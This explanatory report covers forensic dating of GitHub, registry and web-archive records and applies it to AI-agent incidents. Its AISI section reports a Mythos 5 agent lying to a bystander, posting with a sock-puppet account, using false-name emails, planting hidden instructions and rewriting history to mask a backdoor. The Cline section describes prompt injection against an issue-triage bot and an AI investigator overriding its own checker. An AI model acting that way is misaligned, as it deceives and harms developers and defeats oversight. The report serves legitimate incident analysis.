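On 7 October 2025, GitHub removed data from its events to make the feed faster. Push events lost their commit summaries and commit counts. Pull request events lost several fields that were slow to generate. Events for issues, comments and reviews lost the `author_association` field, which gave the author's relationship to the project, such as owner or first-time contributor.

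GitHub described this as "no loss of data" because programs can still request the details through its main interface. That works while the pull request still exists. If its author has deleted it, or GitHub has removed the account, the main interface may return nothing, and investigators most need an archive in these cases. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found no pull request descriptions in the archive after 9 October 2025. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), which relied on records of who wrote each commit, ended its data in September 2025 and concluded that no public source could rebuild those records for later dates.

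The change also broke the usual method of finding force pushes. Brizinov had searched for push events with a commit count of zero, but push events no longer include that count. An investigator now has to take the two hashes from each push and check whether the old commit is an ancestor of the new one. If it isn't, the push was forced. The check needs both commits, so it fails if GitHub has purged the old one.

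The three main incidents of 2026 all happened after these changes, when the archive was least complete. If agents deleted comments or pull requests during them, the archive is less likely to contain the original text than it would have been two years earlier.

### Dates and order inside identifiers

The numbers a platform assigns to posts are also evidence of when they were created. GitHub numbers a repository's issues, pull requests and discussions in one sequence and doesn't reuse numbers. Suppose Ana's repository has number 42, created on Tuesday at 13:50, and number 44, created on Wednesday at 09:10, but number 43 leads to an error page. Someone must have created number 43 between those times. The gap doesn't show who created it, what it contained or when it disappeared. Someone may have deleted it, an owner may have moved it to another repository if it was an issue, or GitHub may have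 hidden it after suspending its author's account.

Package registries, which distribute finished software, record upload times themselves. PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript both publish the time of each release. If an agent publishes a package, that time doesn't depend on the agent's machine or on GitHub. Like a push time, it shows that the files existed by then but not when the agent wrote them.

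The number in the address of a post on X, formerly Twitter, contains the time to the millisecond. Since November 2010, the service has built each number from a count of milliseconds followed by 22 binary digits that identify the machine and separate posts made in the same millisecond. Dividing by 2²² and dropping the remainder leaves the count. Adding a constant then converts it to standard computer time, which counts milliseconds from the start of 1970 in UTC:

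time = ⌊post number ÷ 4,194,304⌋ + 1,288,834,974,657

For example, Wikipedia's account published post 1541815603606036480. Dividing this ID and rounding down gives 367,597,485,448, and adding the constant gives 1,656,432,460,105, which is 28 June 2022 at 16:07:40.105.

The calculation works on a deleted post if someone kept the link. But anyone can type a plausible number into a fake address or a doctored screenshot, so the calculation dates a post only if other evidence shows that the post existed.

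### Two accounts in the Trivy attack

Trivy is a widely used program that scans software for security flaws. According to InfoQ (2026), it was targeted in February 2026 by a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". This self-description doesn't establish what was operating the account. InfoQ counts seven targeted projects and dates the campaign from 21 February, while BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* lists eight repositories and gives a start date of 27 February.

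A different account had attacked Trivy five hours before the start time BoostSecurity gives. The table below combines BoostSecurity's timeline with one that Trivy's lead maintainer compiled from the project's audit logs, which are GitHub's private records of security-related actions in an organisation. Robert reports the maintainer's timeline in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*. All times are UTC.

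| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 Feb, 00:18:19 | MegaGame10418 opens pull request 10252 on Trivy | Public activity |
| 27 Feb, 00:19:20 | The same account closes it | Public activity |
| 27 Feb, 05:12:50 | hackerbot-claw begins its campaign | Public activity |
| 27 Feb, 12:01 | Someone starts using an access token stolen from Trivy | Audit log |
| 27 Feb, 12:36 | A malicious security advisory appears in the repository of Trivy's VS Code extension | Audit log |
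| 28 Feb, 03:17 | hackerbot-claw opens and closes a pull request on Trivy | Audit log |
| 1 Mar, 00:14 | A script starts deleting Trivy's releases | Audit log |
| 1 Mar, 00:27 | The attacker renames the repository and puts an empty one in its place | Audit log |

Pull request 10252 was open for 61 seconds. The pull request and the MegaGame10418 account later disappeared, but BoostSecurity recovered the malicious commit through a surviving fork. The renaming at 00:27 also complicates searches by name, because "aquasecurity/trivy" referred to a different repository from then on.

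An outsider could see from public activity alone that two accounts had attacked the same project with similar methods a day apart. This suggests a link, but the weakness they exploited was well known, and unrelated attackers could have found it independently. Based on the audit logs, Trivy's maintainer wrote that the two were "likely the same attacker". Robert lists the matching details as a country code, a user agent (the text that identifies the program making a request) and the hash of an access token.

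GitHub describes its audit logs as including fields for the user agent and the hashed token, which the public feed lacks. A matching token hash is stronger evidence than a matching country or user agent because it shows that two requests used the same credential, whereas millions of people share a country and many share a user agent. Even with a match, one attacker could have passed the token to another, so the evidence makes it likely, but not certain, that the same attacker made both requests. Outsiders can't check the match because the logs are private.

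Public events show that Trivy's service account, aqua-bot, created branches whose names were the same pair of emoji that hackerbot-claw used in its pull requests, as BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* points out. This is fairly strong evidence linking hackerbot-claw to the stolen token, but it doesn't link hackerbot-claw to MegaGame10418.

hackerbot-claw also left a message saying that it had obtained the token and had revoked it itself, as a well-meaning "white hat". Robert doubted this at the time because the only evidence was the bot's word. On 19 March, an attacker used aqua-bot to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, later said that it had replaced credentials on 1 March but had missed some, which left the attacker with access. BoostSecurity thinks the attacker probably used the same stolen token. If so, the bot's claim was false.

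The March attack also showed that the public feed misses some changes. Besides publishing the new version, the attacker moved dozens of existing version tags in a related project to malicious code. BoostSecurity found that moving a tag by force leaves no trace in GH Archive, because the move neither creates nor deletes a tag. The official advisory, reproduced by GCVE, therefore takes its times from two kinds of record. It dates the new version of Trivy from when the files became publicly available, at 18:22, and the moved tags from the earliest suspicious activity in the private audit log, at about 17:43.

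The attacker then deleted discussion 10265, where people had been working out what happened in February. The feed has an event for creating a discussion but none for deleting one.

Only an organisation's owners can read its audit log, and the log doesn't include page views. New entries can appear late, as they did for about four hours on 7 and 8 October 2025, according to GitHub (2025). GitHub keeps entries for Git activity, such as pushes and clones, for only seven days unless a large customer has arranged to export them, and it doesn't offer them at all on its free and team plans. If Ana runs her library from a free organisation account, she can't look up which token made a push, so the public event may be the best record she can get.

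## Archived copies of pages that were edited or removed

GitHub's event feed has no entry for an edited or deleted comment, and GH Archive has missed most comments since the middle of 2025. If Ana rewrites the agent's reply, or GitHub takes down the pull request, the best evidence of the original wording may be a copy of the page that somebody saved before the change. Web archives store such copies, called captures, and date each one.

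### How three archives make and date their copies

The Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit library Internet Archive, is the largest web archive. Its crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page, capture pages on their own schedule, and anyone can ask it to save a particular page. Either way, the archive's machine requests the page, stores what the website sends back and records the time. That time appears as 14 digits in the capture's address, so 20260728151000 means 28 July 2026 at 15:10:00 UTC. Neither the website nor the person requesting the capture can set this time.

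A single capture shows that the text was on the page by that time, but not when it was added. A second capture can narrow this down. If the wording of the agent's reply about the year 2000 differs between captures from 15:00 and 18:00, someone edited it during those three hours.

Another archive, archive.today, captures a page only when a user asks. It opens the page in a browser, waits for the page's scripts (small programs that run in the browser) to finish, and saves the result with a screenshot. The saved copy runs no scripts, so it normally stays close to what a visitor saw.

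Software Heritage, which Rapaport and colleagues used to count rewritten histories, copies repositories instead of web pages. On each visit it records the time and the latest commit on every branch, then stores any commits it doesn't already have. Every commit found on a visit must therefore have existed by that time. The archive also keeps Git's hashes, so a reader can check the contents against them.

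| Archive | What starts a copy | What it stores | What it misses in a pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | A crawler or a user | The files the website sent, including images and scripts | Anything that loads only after a click |
| archive.today | A user | The page as a browser displayed it, with a screenshot | Anything that loads only after a click |
| Software Heritage | A scheduled visit or a user | Files and commits, often including those proposed in pull requests | The description, comments and reviews |

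### What the copies leave out

An archive normally visits a page as a stranger would, without logging in. It can't reach private repositories, audit logs or most session logs.

A single capture doesn't save an entire public pull request. The conversation, commits and changed lines have separate addresses, so saving one doesn't save the others. GitHub also hides the middle of a long discussion behind a "Load more" button and shows a comment's edit history only when a reader clicks on it. A capture of an edited comment therefore tends to contain the latest wording and an "edited" label, but not the earlier versions.

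It is safer to take the time of a GitHub comment from the archived page's code than from the displayed text. The code contains the exact time, but a script displays recent times as phrases such as "3 hours ago". In an archive.today copy, that phrase is relative to the moment of capture. A Wayback Machine copy may still run the script, which then counts back from the reader's own clock.

The lack of a capture is very weak evidence that a page never existed. A crawler will probably never visit a pull request that exists for two days in a small project, so a copy depends on somebody thinking to save one. The Internet Archive also hides captures at the request of some site owners. A capture records only what the archive's machine received on one visit, and a website can send that machine a different page from the one it sends to ordinary visitors.

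### One page assembled from several days

The Wayback Machine stores a page's text, images and scripts as separate files, each with its own capture time. When a reader opens a capture from Tuesday, the archive shows Tuesday's text with the copy of each image captured closest to that time, which may be from Friday or the following year.

An archived page can mislead an investigator if the archive saved the page and its images at different times. Many software projects display a badge on their front page, an image that reads "passing" or "failing" depending on the latest test results. The badge's address stays the same while the image changes. Suppose a project's tests failed on Tuesday and a developer fixed the failures on Thursday. If the archive saved the page on Tuesday but didn't save the badge until Friday, the capture dated Tuesday would display "passing".

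Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel measured the problem in *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015). They counted a page as coherent if there was evidence that each part existed in its displayed form when the archive saved the main text. For example, an image passes if it last changed before that moment and the archive saved it afterwards. At most 17.9% of the pages they rebuilt were both coherent and complete. The figure is over ten years old and covers the web in general, where pages contain many images. A GitHub discussion is mostly text, and comments in the page's main file all share one capture time. The Wayback Machine lists the dates of a page's parts under "About this capture", so a reader who checks them can easily detect the badge problem.

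### Changing what a capture displays

Attackers can also exploit this mixing of dates. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner (2017) showed in *Rewriting History* that an attacker can change what readers see in a Wayback Machine capture without breaking into the archive. For example, an old page may load a script from another company's website, and the archive may never have saved that script. If the company later gives up its web address, an attacker can register it, publish a new script there and ask the archive to save it. When a reader opens the old page, the archive loads the attacker's script in place of the missing one, and that script can replace the text on the screen without changing the stored text.

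Some captures also fetched files from the live web because a script built the file's address as it ran. The Internet Archive has since told browsers to block most such requests. The first attack works only if the attacker controls an address that the old page uses. This is hard with a GitHub page, whose scripts come from GitHub, but easier with a personal blog full of third-party widgets. An investigator can avoid both problems by adding `id_` after the 14-digit timestamp in a capture's address, which returns the page's original file without the archive's changes. Reading that file as plain text keeps any scripts from running.

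An archive's operator has more power to alter captures than any outsider. In February 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia decided to phase out links to archive.today after finding captures that its operator had apparently altered to insert the name of a blogger the operator was in a dispute with. The operator is anonymous, and the site publishes no hashes that would let a reader detect such a change. A capture from archive.today is still useful as a lead, but it needs support from a second archive or from someone who saw the page. Courts usually want a witness or a sworn statement about how an archive works before they accept a capture.

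### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, the evidence about one pull request included archived messages, emails and the complete private logs of the operator, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so no agent had to break out of the test environment to reach real people.

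According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs. The table combines these totals with a figure from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which attributes nine of the ten runs to Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
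|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are a poor basis for comparing the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that the institute hasn't shown that the two models were tested under matching conditions. The runs also affected each other, because agents left messages and login details on GitHub that agents in other runs found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single run.

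Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* summarises the institute's technical report on that 34.5-hour run. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for terms from the exercise, and coincidental matches led it to two developers who had no connection with the test. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the simulated network would automatically install new versions of one developer's project. It then opened a pull request that hid malicious code behind a real bug fix. It also emailed both developers under false names and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a GitHub issue.

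Willison (2026) transcribes the report's timeline of the public exchange that followed. A bystander warned that the pull request contained malware, and the agent's account replied, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." A second account then said it had done its own review of the code and found no malware, and the first account thanked it for "the independent verification".

The agent also edited its earlier posts and force-pushed a rewritten history. It called the malicious code an accident, and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent claimed the code was left over from private testing. The maintainer closed the pull request without merging it.

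The institute learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour. They later reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages, and published their findings on 4 August, replacing the names of people and accounts with labels.

### What Reuters could check

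Reuters later identified the bystander as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had been looking for projects to contribute to. The news agency corroborated his exchange with the agent through archived GitHub messages and contemporaneous emails. The article doesn't specify which archive held the messages or who sent the emails. Email complements archived pages well because GitHub sends new comments to the inboxes of people who follow a discussion, and later edits on the website don't change those copies. If Demir received the agent's comments this way, he had the original wording of posts that the agent later changed.

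The force push would also have left evidence, although The Hacker News describes the agent as rewriting the history "to erase the evidence". A pull request's timeline normally shows a notice of each force push, with shortened hashes of the commits before and after it. An archived copy of the timeline would preserve that notice, including the hash needed to open the replaced commit.

Reuters' account clarified who had spotted the attack, which AISI's summary had left vague. The summary said that a human maintainer "caught and refused to approve" the code, and mentioned separately that a member of the public had opened it in an isolated environment. In the archived exchange, Demir gave the warning and the maintainer eventually agreed with him. AISI wasn't hiding Demir's part, since the technical report includes it under a label. But someone who read only the summary would probably have wrongly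 credited the maintainer with spotting the attack.

Accounts differ on how the problem was discovered. According to Gooding, the person who gave the warning recognised malicious instructions in a related issue, tested the code and then warned the maintainer. SC Media reports that Demir found that issue while already investigating the pull request. GitHub's timestamps could establish which warning he posted first, but not which problem he noticed first. Sources also disagree about the start date. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* uses 26 July, a day later than the institute's date, without explaining why. An archived copy could show when the pull request opened, but the first unsanctioned action may have happened elsewhere.

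### What the private logs added

Anyone reading the pull request could have worked out that the code was malicious. Demir did so by running it in isolation, and also asked Claude for a second opinion. Working out almost everything else required the institute's logs.

| Question | Pull request and its copies | The institute's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Who defended the change? | Two accounts that appeared to belong to different people | One agent, which had created both |
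| Why did the second account post when it did? | The times of the comments | The agent chose the delay to make the accounts look unconnected |
| What was the purpose? | To get malicious code into the project | To enter a simulated network unrelated to the project |
| What happened outside GitHub? | Nothing visible | Emails and five file transfers, two of them with malicious contents |
| Did the recipients open the files? | Unknown | Unknown |

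The second row shows how accurate timestamps can mislead. GitHub would have recorded the times of both comments correctly, but a reader could reasonably have taken the gap between them as a sign that two people were responding separately. In the timeline that Willison transcribes, the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The timeline labels this as a summary of the model's reasoning, so the exact words may not be the agent's own, but the plan is clear enough.

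Demir told Reuters that he had assumed he was arguing with a person "because it was clearly lying to me", and that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". Nothing in the exchange that Reuters reported indicated that he was not arguing with a person.

The logs also allowed experiments on motive. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the transcript up to just before the agent submitted the malicious change and condensed it into a summary, as the evaluation software routinely did during long runs. They then added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. A simulator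 supplied the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

When the researchers asked the model directly, it needed about four additions before it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behavior didn't change, and it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 additions. When they then inserted a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

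These results count against the idea that the agent would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. But they come from reruns, so they can't establish what the agent concluded during the original run. Järviniemi and colleagues favor the explanation that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting bad arguments that let it continue the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human developer who uses a coding assistant would have the same file. The file was publicly visible on GitHub, but the inference appeared only in the logs.

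Private logs can also reveal incidents that outsiders haven't noticed. The institute searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Outsiders couldn't have run that search on public records because they wouldn't have known which accounts to look for.

### Should the artefacts have come down?

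Before publishing its findings, the institute worked with GitHub to remove artefacts the agents had left. GitHub also suspended the fake accounts that Reuters identified. Suspending an account can by itself hide the pull requests it opened and other people's replies to them. The institute's post doesn't list what was removed, so an outsider can't tell how much of the public record survives on GitHub itself.

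There were good reasons to act quickly. The malicious commits would have stayed available after the maintainer closed the pull request. A person reading the issue would not see the hidden instructions, but a coding assistant that requested its text would receive them. In another run, code from the agent's repositories ran automatically in at least 53 of GitHub's containers (isolated environments for running software), although the institute found no sign that it escaped from them.

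Pages were also removed to keep other agents from using their contents. One agent had left a working GitHub credential in public, and agents in separate runs found it and took control of the account. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* relays OpenAI's account that its own model tried to recover accounts by reusing GitHub tokens another agent had left. Leaving this material online as evidence would have kept supplying later agents with credentials and instructions.

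Removal also made the incident harder to check independently. The institute operated these agents, did most of the investigating, and was one of the two organisations involved in taking the evidence down. There is no sign that it used this position to protect itself. It disclosed the incident within about a week, including many damaging facts that no reader of the pull request could have known. Reuters corroborated one exchange, but for most of the other actions the public has to rely on the institute and the AI companies.

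Some of the removed repositories might have helped outsiders check for harm, for instance by revealing whether anyone had copied them. In August, the institute wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". In October, AISI (2026) stated more firmly that "no real-world harm was caused". The August wording seems better supported, because the institute couldn't establish whether people had opened the files the agent sent.

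Taking down the code and the credentials was right. The case for removing the conversation is weaker, because most of the comments were harmless once the dangerous links and hidden instructions had gone. A better arrangement would protect users and still let someone check the record, and sealed copies could do both:

1. GitHub hides the dangerous material from the public at once, without deleting it.
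2. It saves a complete copy, including the comments with all their earlier versions, the commits replaced by force pushes and the platform's own timestamps.
3. It computes a hash of each item and publishes the hashes with a dated list of what it has removed and why.
4. An organisation other than the operator keeps the sealed copy and admits named reviewers under agreed terms.
5. The public gets a version without the malicious code, the credentials or the personal details of people the agent targeted.

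If someone later releases a sealed comment, anyone can recompute its hash and compare it with the published one. An outsider could guess the wording of a short comment and test each guess against the hash, but adding a long random value to each item before hashing prevents this. The hashes can't show whether GitHub left something out of the copy, so the reviewers would also need GitHub's internal records.

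The institute has already used a similar arrangement for its transcripts. Under terms agreed with Anthropic, a few researchers at the two organisations could read the unredacted versions, while a larger group worked from redacted ones. The institute was also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review. The same terms could cover the removed GitHub pages, so that METR could compare the agent's log of each comment with the version GitHub published.

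Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* notes that other operators may have no comparable way to notify affected people, and advises them to check now whether they could reconstruct an agent's instructions, credentials, outside contacts and leftover artefacts. An operator who discovers an incident late, or doesn't keep logs, may need the public copy most. Hiding a page takes effect immediately, so users don't have to remain exposed while someone saves it.

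## Putting records together into a dated timeline

Commits, platform events and archived pages each date only part of what an agent did, and some of the dates are wrong. An investigator can compare them to narrow down when an event happened. The event happened after everything it contains became available and before any independent record of it was made.

### Earliest and latest possible times

In this invented example, all times are in UTC. A developer called Ben pushes a commit to Ana's library, and GitHub records the push at 15:10. Nobody else has access to Ben's commit before then. Ana's agent makes a commit with Ben's as its parent, and its author and committer dates are both 14:02. GitHub records the push of the agent's commit at 15:40.

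The agent's commit contains the hash of Ben's commit, which the agent couldn't have had before 15:10. GitHub had received the agent's commit by 15:40. The stated time of 14:02 is therefore false, and the agent made the commit between 15:10 and 15:40.

We can't tell from these limits why the date is false. A laptop clock 68 to 98 minutes slow would produce it, and so would someone setting the date on purpose. A whole-hour time zone error wouldn't, because adding one hour gives 15:02, which is too early, and adding two gives 16:02, which is after the push. If the author date alone read 14:02, the most likely explanation would be an ordinary rebase.

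The earlier limit also depends on an assumption about how Ben shared his commit. If he had emailed it to Ana at 13:30, the agent could have built on it from then on, and 14:02 could be correct.

When several records bear on the same event, the tightest limits count:

latest of the "not before" times ≤ true time ≤ earliest of the "not after" times

If the left side comes out later than the right, at least one record or assumption is wrong.

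The method works on a real case. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of the command-line tool for Cline, a coding agent, on npm. This version also installed OpenClaw, another agent. Michael Bargury, who had worked out the order of events in the Amazon Q case, investigated with RAPTOR and published the results in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). He traced the attack to an issue that an account called glthub-actions had opened on Cline's repository three weeks before the release. The issue's title contained instructions for the AI system that sorted new issues, along with the hash of a malicious commit.

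That commit is dated 03:41 UTC on 28 January. The attacker made it in a fork created at 03:39, and GH Archive records the issue with the commit's hash in its title at 03:51:19. A commit's hash can't be known before its contents exist, so the commit must have been made within those twelve minutes, which makes its stated time plausible. *Claude Code transcript* (2026), Bargury's log of the RAPTOR run, shows that GitHub had signed the commit as an edit made on its website, so the date probably came from GitHub's clock rather than the attacker's.

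### Making the clocks comparable

Times from different sources need to be converted to one time zone, normally UTC, before they are compared. Bargury's report dates the issue to 27 January in one place and 28 January in another. Both dates are right, because 10:51 p.m. in New York was 03:51 the next day in UTC.

The same report's time for Cline's security advisory must be wrong, because 12:18 a.m. Eastern time on 17 February is six hours before the unauthorised release that the advisory describes. According to the log, the advisory appeared at 22:18 UTC on the 17th, which is 5:18 p.m. Eastern. That was 12:18 a.m. on the 18th in a time zone two hours ahead of UTC, so Bargury probably copied a local time and mislabelled it as Eastern.

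One of RAPTOR's agents made a conversion error that is harder to notice. npm had stamped the unauthorised release 1771327611398, a count of milliseconds since the start of 1970, which is 11:26:51 UTC. The agent printed 18:26:51, seven hours too late. It made the same error for the corrected version, so the interval between the two releases was still about eight hours, and checking it would not have revealed the error.

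An outside record shows that the release can't have happened at 18:26. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a monitoring system at the security company StepSecurity detected the release at 11:40 UTC. The monitor's time is about 13 minutes after npm's because it is the time of detection. Many logs record when a system noticed or stored an event, which shows only the latest time the event could have happened.

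Because GitHub's feed can run hours late, an investigator should repeat any search that found nothing soon after an incident.

Timestamps can be wrong. *SoK* (2020), a survey of AI in digital forensics, lists clock drift, manual changes to the clock, and ordinary system processes that overwrite timestamps. An investigator can estimate a clock's error from an event that two machines recorded. Suppose Ana's laptop logged a comment at 14:00:10 and GitHub recorded receiving it at 14:05:12. The laptop's clock was probably about five minutes slow, so adding five minutes to its log entries from around that time should roughly correct them. The correction is less reliable for entries further from that moment, because the clock may have drifted or reset itself.

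Public records alone sometimes show that a committer's clock was fast. If a commit is dated ten minutes after it was pushed, the clock was at least ten minutes fast, unless someone set the date by hand.

### Sources that copy one another

Two sources are independent if an error in one doesn't make the same error more likely in the other. If GitHub's clock were wrong, GH Archive and ClickHouse's copy of GH Archive would both show the same wrong time. StepSecurity's monitor is partly independent of npm because it found the release through npm but timed the detection with its own clock.

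Shared mistakes can reveal copying. One of RAPTOR's agents extracted a commit hash from a blog post and noted that it had 39 characters instead of the usual 40. If another account of the incident gave the hash with the same character missing, the two would almost certainly have the same origin.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher who had found the flaw in Cline's issue-sorting system, wrote the blog post. In it, he said he had reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times without a response. RAPTOR's first report included these dates in its timeline. When Bargury asked where the dates came from, the system's reply attributed all of them to Khan's post, according to the outline of the run in *Claude Code transcript*. A later version of the report labelled the dates "UNVERIFIED".

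Khan's account may well be accurate, but Bargury's published report omits the label and states as fact that Cline had known since 1 January. A journalist who cited both the report and the blog post would have only one independent source.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. It multiplies the odds:

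odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the odds start at 1 to 1 and the evidence is four times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80% for the first hypothesis. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses doesn't change the odds, however suspicious it looks.

RAPTOR's first report on Cline wrongly attributed the attack to Khan, partly because the glthub-actions account no longer existed, which the report called typical of a researcher tidying up after a test. But attackers delete their accounts too, and GitHub suspends accounts that attack projects, so the account was about as likely to be missing if the attacker was a criminal as if they were a researcher. The report also cited the fact that OpenClaw is legitimate software, which is some evidence about the attacker's purpose but very little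 about whether the attacker was Khan.

An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent under each hypothesis. Five articles that repeat the same advisory together supply only one ratio.

### What a missing record is worth

Suppose someone claims that an agent opened an issue, but a search of an event archive finds no record of it. Let m be the share of such events that the archive misses. If the agent did open the issue, the search will find nothing with probability m. If it didn't, the search will find nothing with probability 1, assuming the archive contains no false records. The likelihood ratio is therefore m, so finding no record multiplies the odds that the agent opened the issue by m.

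If m is 0.02, even odds on the claim fall to 0.02:1, a probability of about 2%. If other evidence had already made the claim 90% probable, the odds fall from 9:1 to 0.18:1, a probability of about 15%.

The value of m should cover every way the search could fail, including ways unrelated to the archive. If there is a 30% chance that the agent used an account the investigator doesn't know about, the search fails in that 30% of cases plus 2% of the other 70%, so m is 0.314. In August 2026, when GH Archive held only about 2% of new issues, m for an issue was about 0.98.

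| Chance that the search misses the event (m) | Claim started at 50% | Claim started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.314 | 24% | 74% |
| 0.98 | 49% | 90% |

Multiplying the ratios for several missing events overstates the evidence if a single outage could explain all the gaps. Suppose someone claims that the agent opened an issue and posted two comments within ten minutes, and the archive has none of the three events. Multiplying 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 gives 0.000008, or odds of 125,000 to 1 against a claim that started at even odds. That is correct only if the archive loses each event independently. If it misses 2% of events because it is offline 2% of the time, one outage could remove all three, and the ratio for the whole group is about 0.02, which is 2,500 times the multiplied figure.

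An investigator can test for an outage by looking for other projects' events from the same minutes. If there are none, the archive was probably offline, and the missing events are not evidence for or against activity in the project. If there are plenty, an outage is unlikely, but the archive may still have dropped some events because the feed was busy.

The rule in RAPTOR's instructions that an empty search disproves a claim would be valid only if m were zero. The same document's troubleshooting list includes ordinary mistakes that can produce an empty result, such as a misspelled username or a date range in the wrong time zone. For a type of event that the feed never carries, like the workflow events in the Amazon Q case, m is 1 and an empty search provides no evidence about whether the event happened.

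The Cline investigation shows how the rule can fail even when the archive works. RAPTOR searched for activity by Khan's main account on Cline's repository between 2024 and February 2026 and found no events. Under the rule, that would disprove a claim that Khan had ever forked the project. But he had forked it on 2 January with another account, gcbrun, and GH Archive recorded the fork. The agent that ran the search did note that it couldn't rule out a second account.

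A missing item is more informative when something else, such as a link or an issue number, shows that it once existed, because the investigator then at least knows that it disappeared. McCarthy and Cohen list such cases under the heading "Absence as evidence", including deleted users, deleted forks and missing workflow logs.

### RAPTOR's procedure and the Cline run

RAPTOR divides an investigation of a public repository among specialised agents, with one agent coordinating the rest:

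1. Collection. Several agents search in parallel through GH Archive, GitHub itself, the Wayback Machine and a full clone of the repository. Another extracts details from a security report if the user supplies one.
2. Hypothesis. An agent drafts an explanation from the collected evidence or asks for more. By default, it can ask three times.
3. Re-checking. Another agent fetches every piece of evidence again from its original source.
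4. Rebuttal. A checking agent rejects any draft that cites missing or unverified evidence, and the drafting agent revises it, again up to three times by default.
5. Report. The last agent writes up the accepted explanation, with a timeline that cites evidence for every entry.

Separating drafting from checking is sensible, as is requiring a citation for every claim. Re-checking has a narrower use than the instructions suggest. The tool that does it, "ConsistencyVerifier" (described in *github-evidence-kit*), can catch an invented record or a time that an agent copied wrongly.

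Fetching a blog post twice doesn't make its claims more reliable, and repeating an empty search can't reveal an event that the source never recorded. The tool also doesn't test whether the evidence supports the conclusion. RAPTOR's advice, "Don't second-guess the verification pipeline", is therefore bad advice for anything beyond whether the stored copy matches the source.

In the Cline run on 18 February 2026, the coordinating agent skipped the procedure's re-checking step. The first draft blamed Khan, and the checker rejected it, partly because it cited six evidence numbers that didn't exist. The second draft was much better. It marked the links between the accounts as unverified and offered three explanations, one of them an attack by a stranger. The checker rejected this draft too, because some of the new evidence wasn't in the main file and there was no re-checking report.

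The coordinating agent then merged the files. It wrote a third draft itself instead of sending the second back to the checker. The new draft had "confirmed" in its file name and blamed Khan with "HIGH" confidence. The system had discarded its most careful answer because of a filing problem and returned to the accusation it had already rejected.

The filing problem also affected the stored events that the log displays, not just the merge. The account name in those events had become "unknown", so anyone searching them by account name would have found nothing, although GH Archive had the names.

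In his first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, Bargury wrote that RAPTOR had identified the malicious account and issue within five minutes and had "nailed it". The file times in the log suggest that finding the issue took closer to half an hour, which is still quick. Search was the system's strong point. It recovered the original title of a deleted issue, even though the attacker had changed the title to "user error" five minutes after opening the issue.

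The attribution changed when Khan replied. He confirmed that gcbrun and a second test account were his and said that glthub-actions was not. He also explained how someone else could have used his technique in the issue of 28 January, before his blog post described it on 9 February. His test repository had been public, with the technique visible from 2 January. Treating the blog post as the first publication was the same mistake as overlooking Ben's email.

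According to *Claude Code transcript*, RAPTOR's revised report assigned "HIGH" confidence to the statement that glthub-actions wasn't Khan, based on his denial. A denial is weak evidence by itself, since almost anyone accused would make one. But the accusation never had good evidence behind it, so it should have been rejected even without his denial.

The same revision gave "LOW" confidence to the claim that glthub-actions had published the unauthorised release, because there was no direct evidence. Bargury's final report, a day later, includes the claim in a "HIGH confidence" attribution but gives no direct evidence for it either. The issue came 20 days before the release, and Khan's post made the technique widely known in between, so a second attacker could have published the release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* refers more cautiously to "an unknown actor".

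### Tests of AI investigators

A single run can't show how often AI investigators make such mistakes. *SoK* noted in 2020 that timelines with verified answers were very hard to obtain. Researchers have since built tests around attacks whose details they know. These tests mostly use cloud logs or disk copies, so their results apply only loosely to public records.

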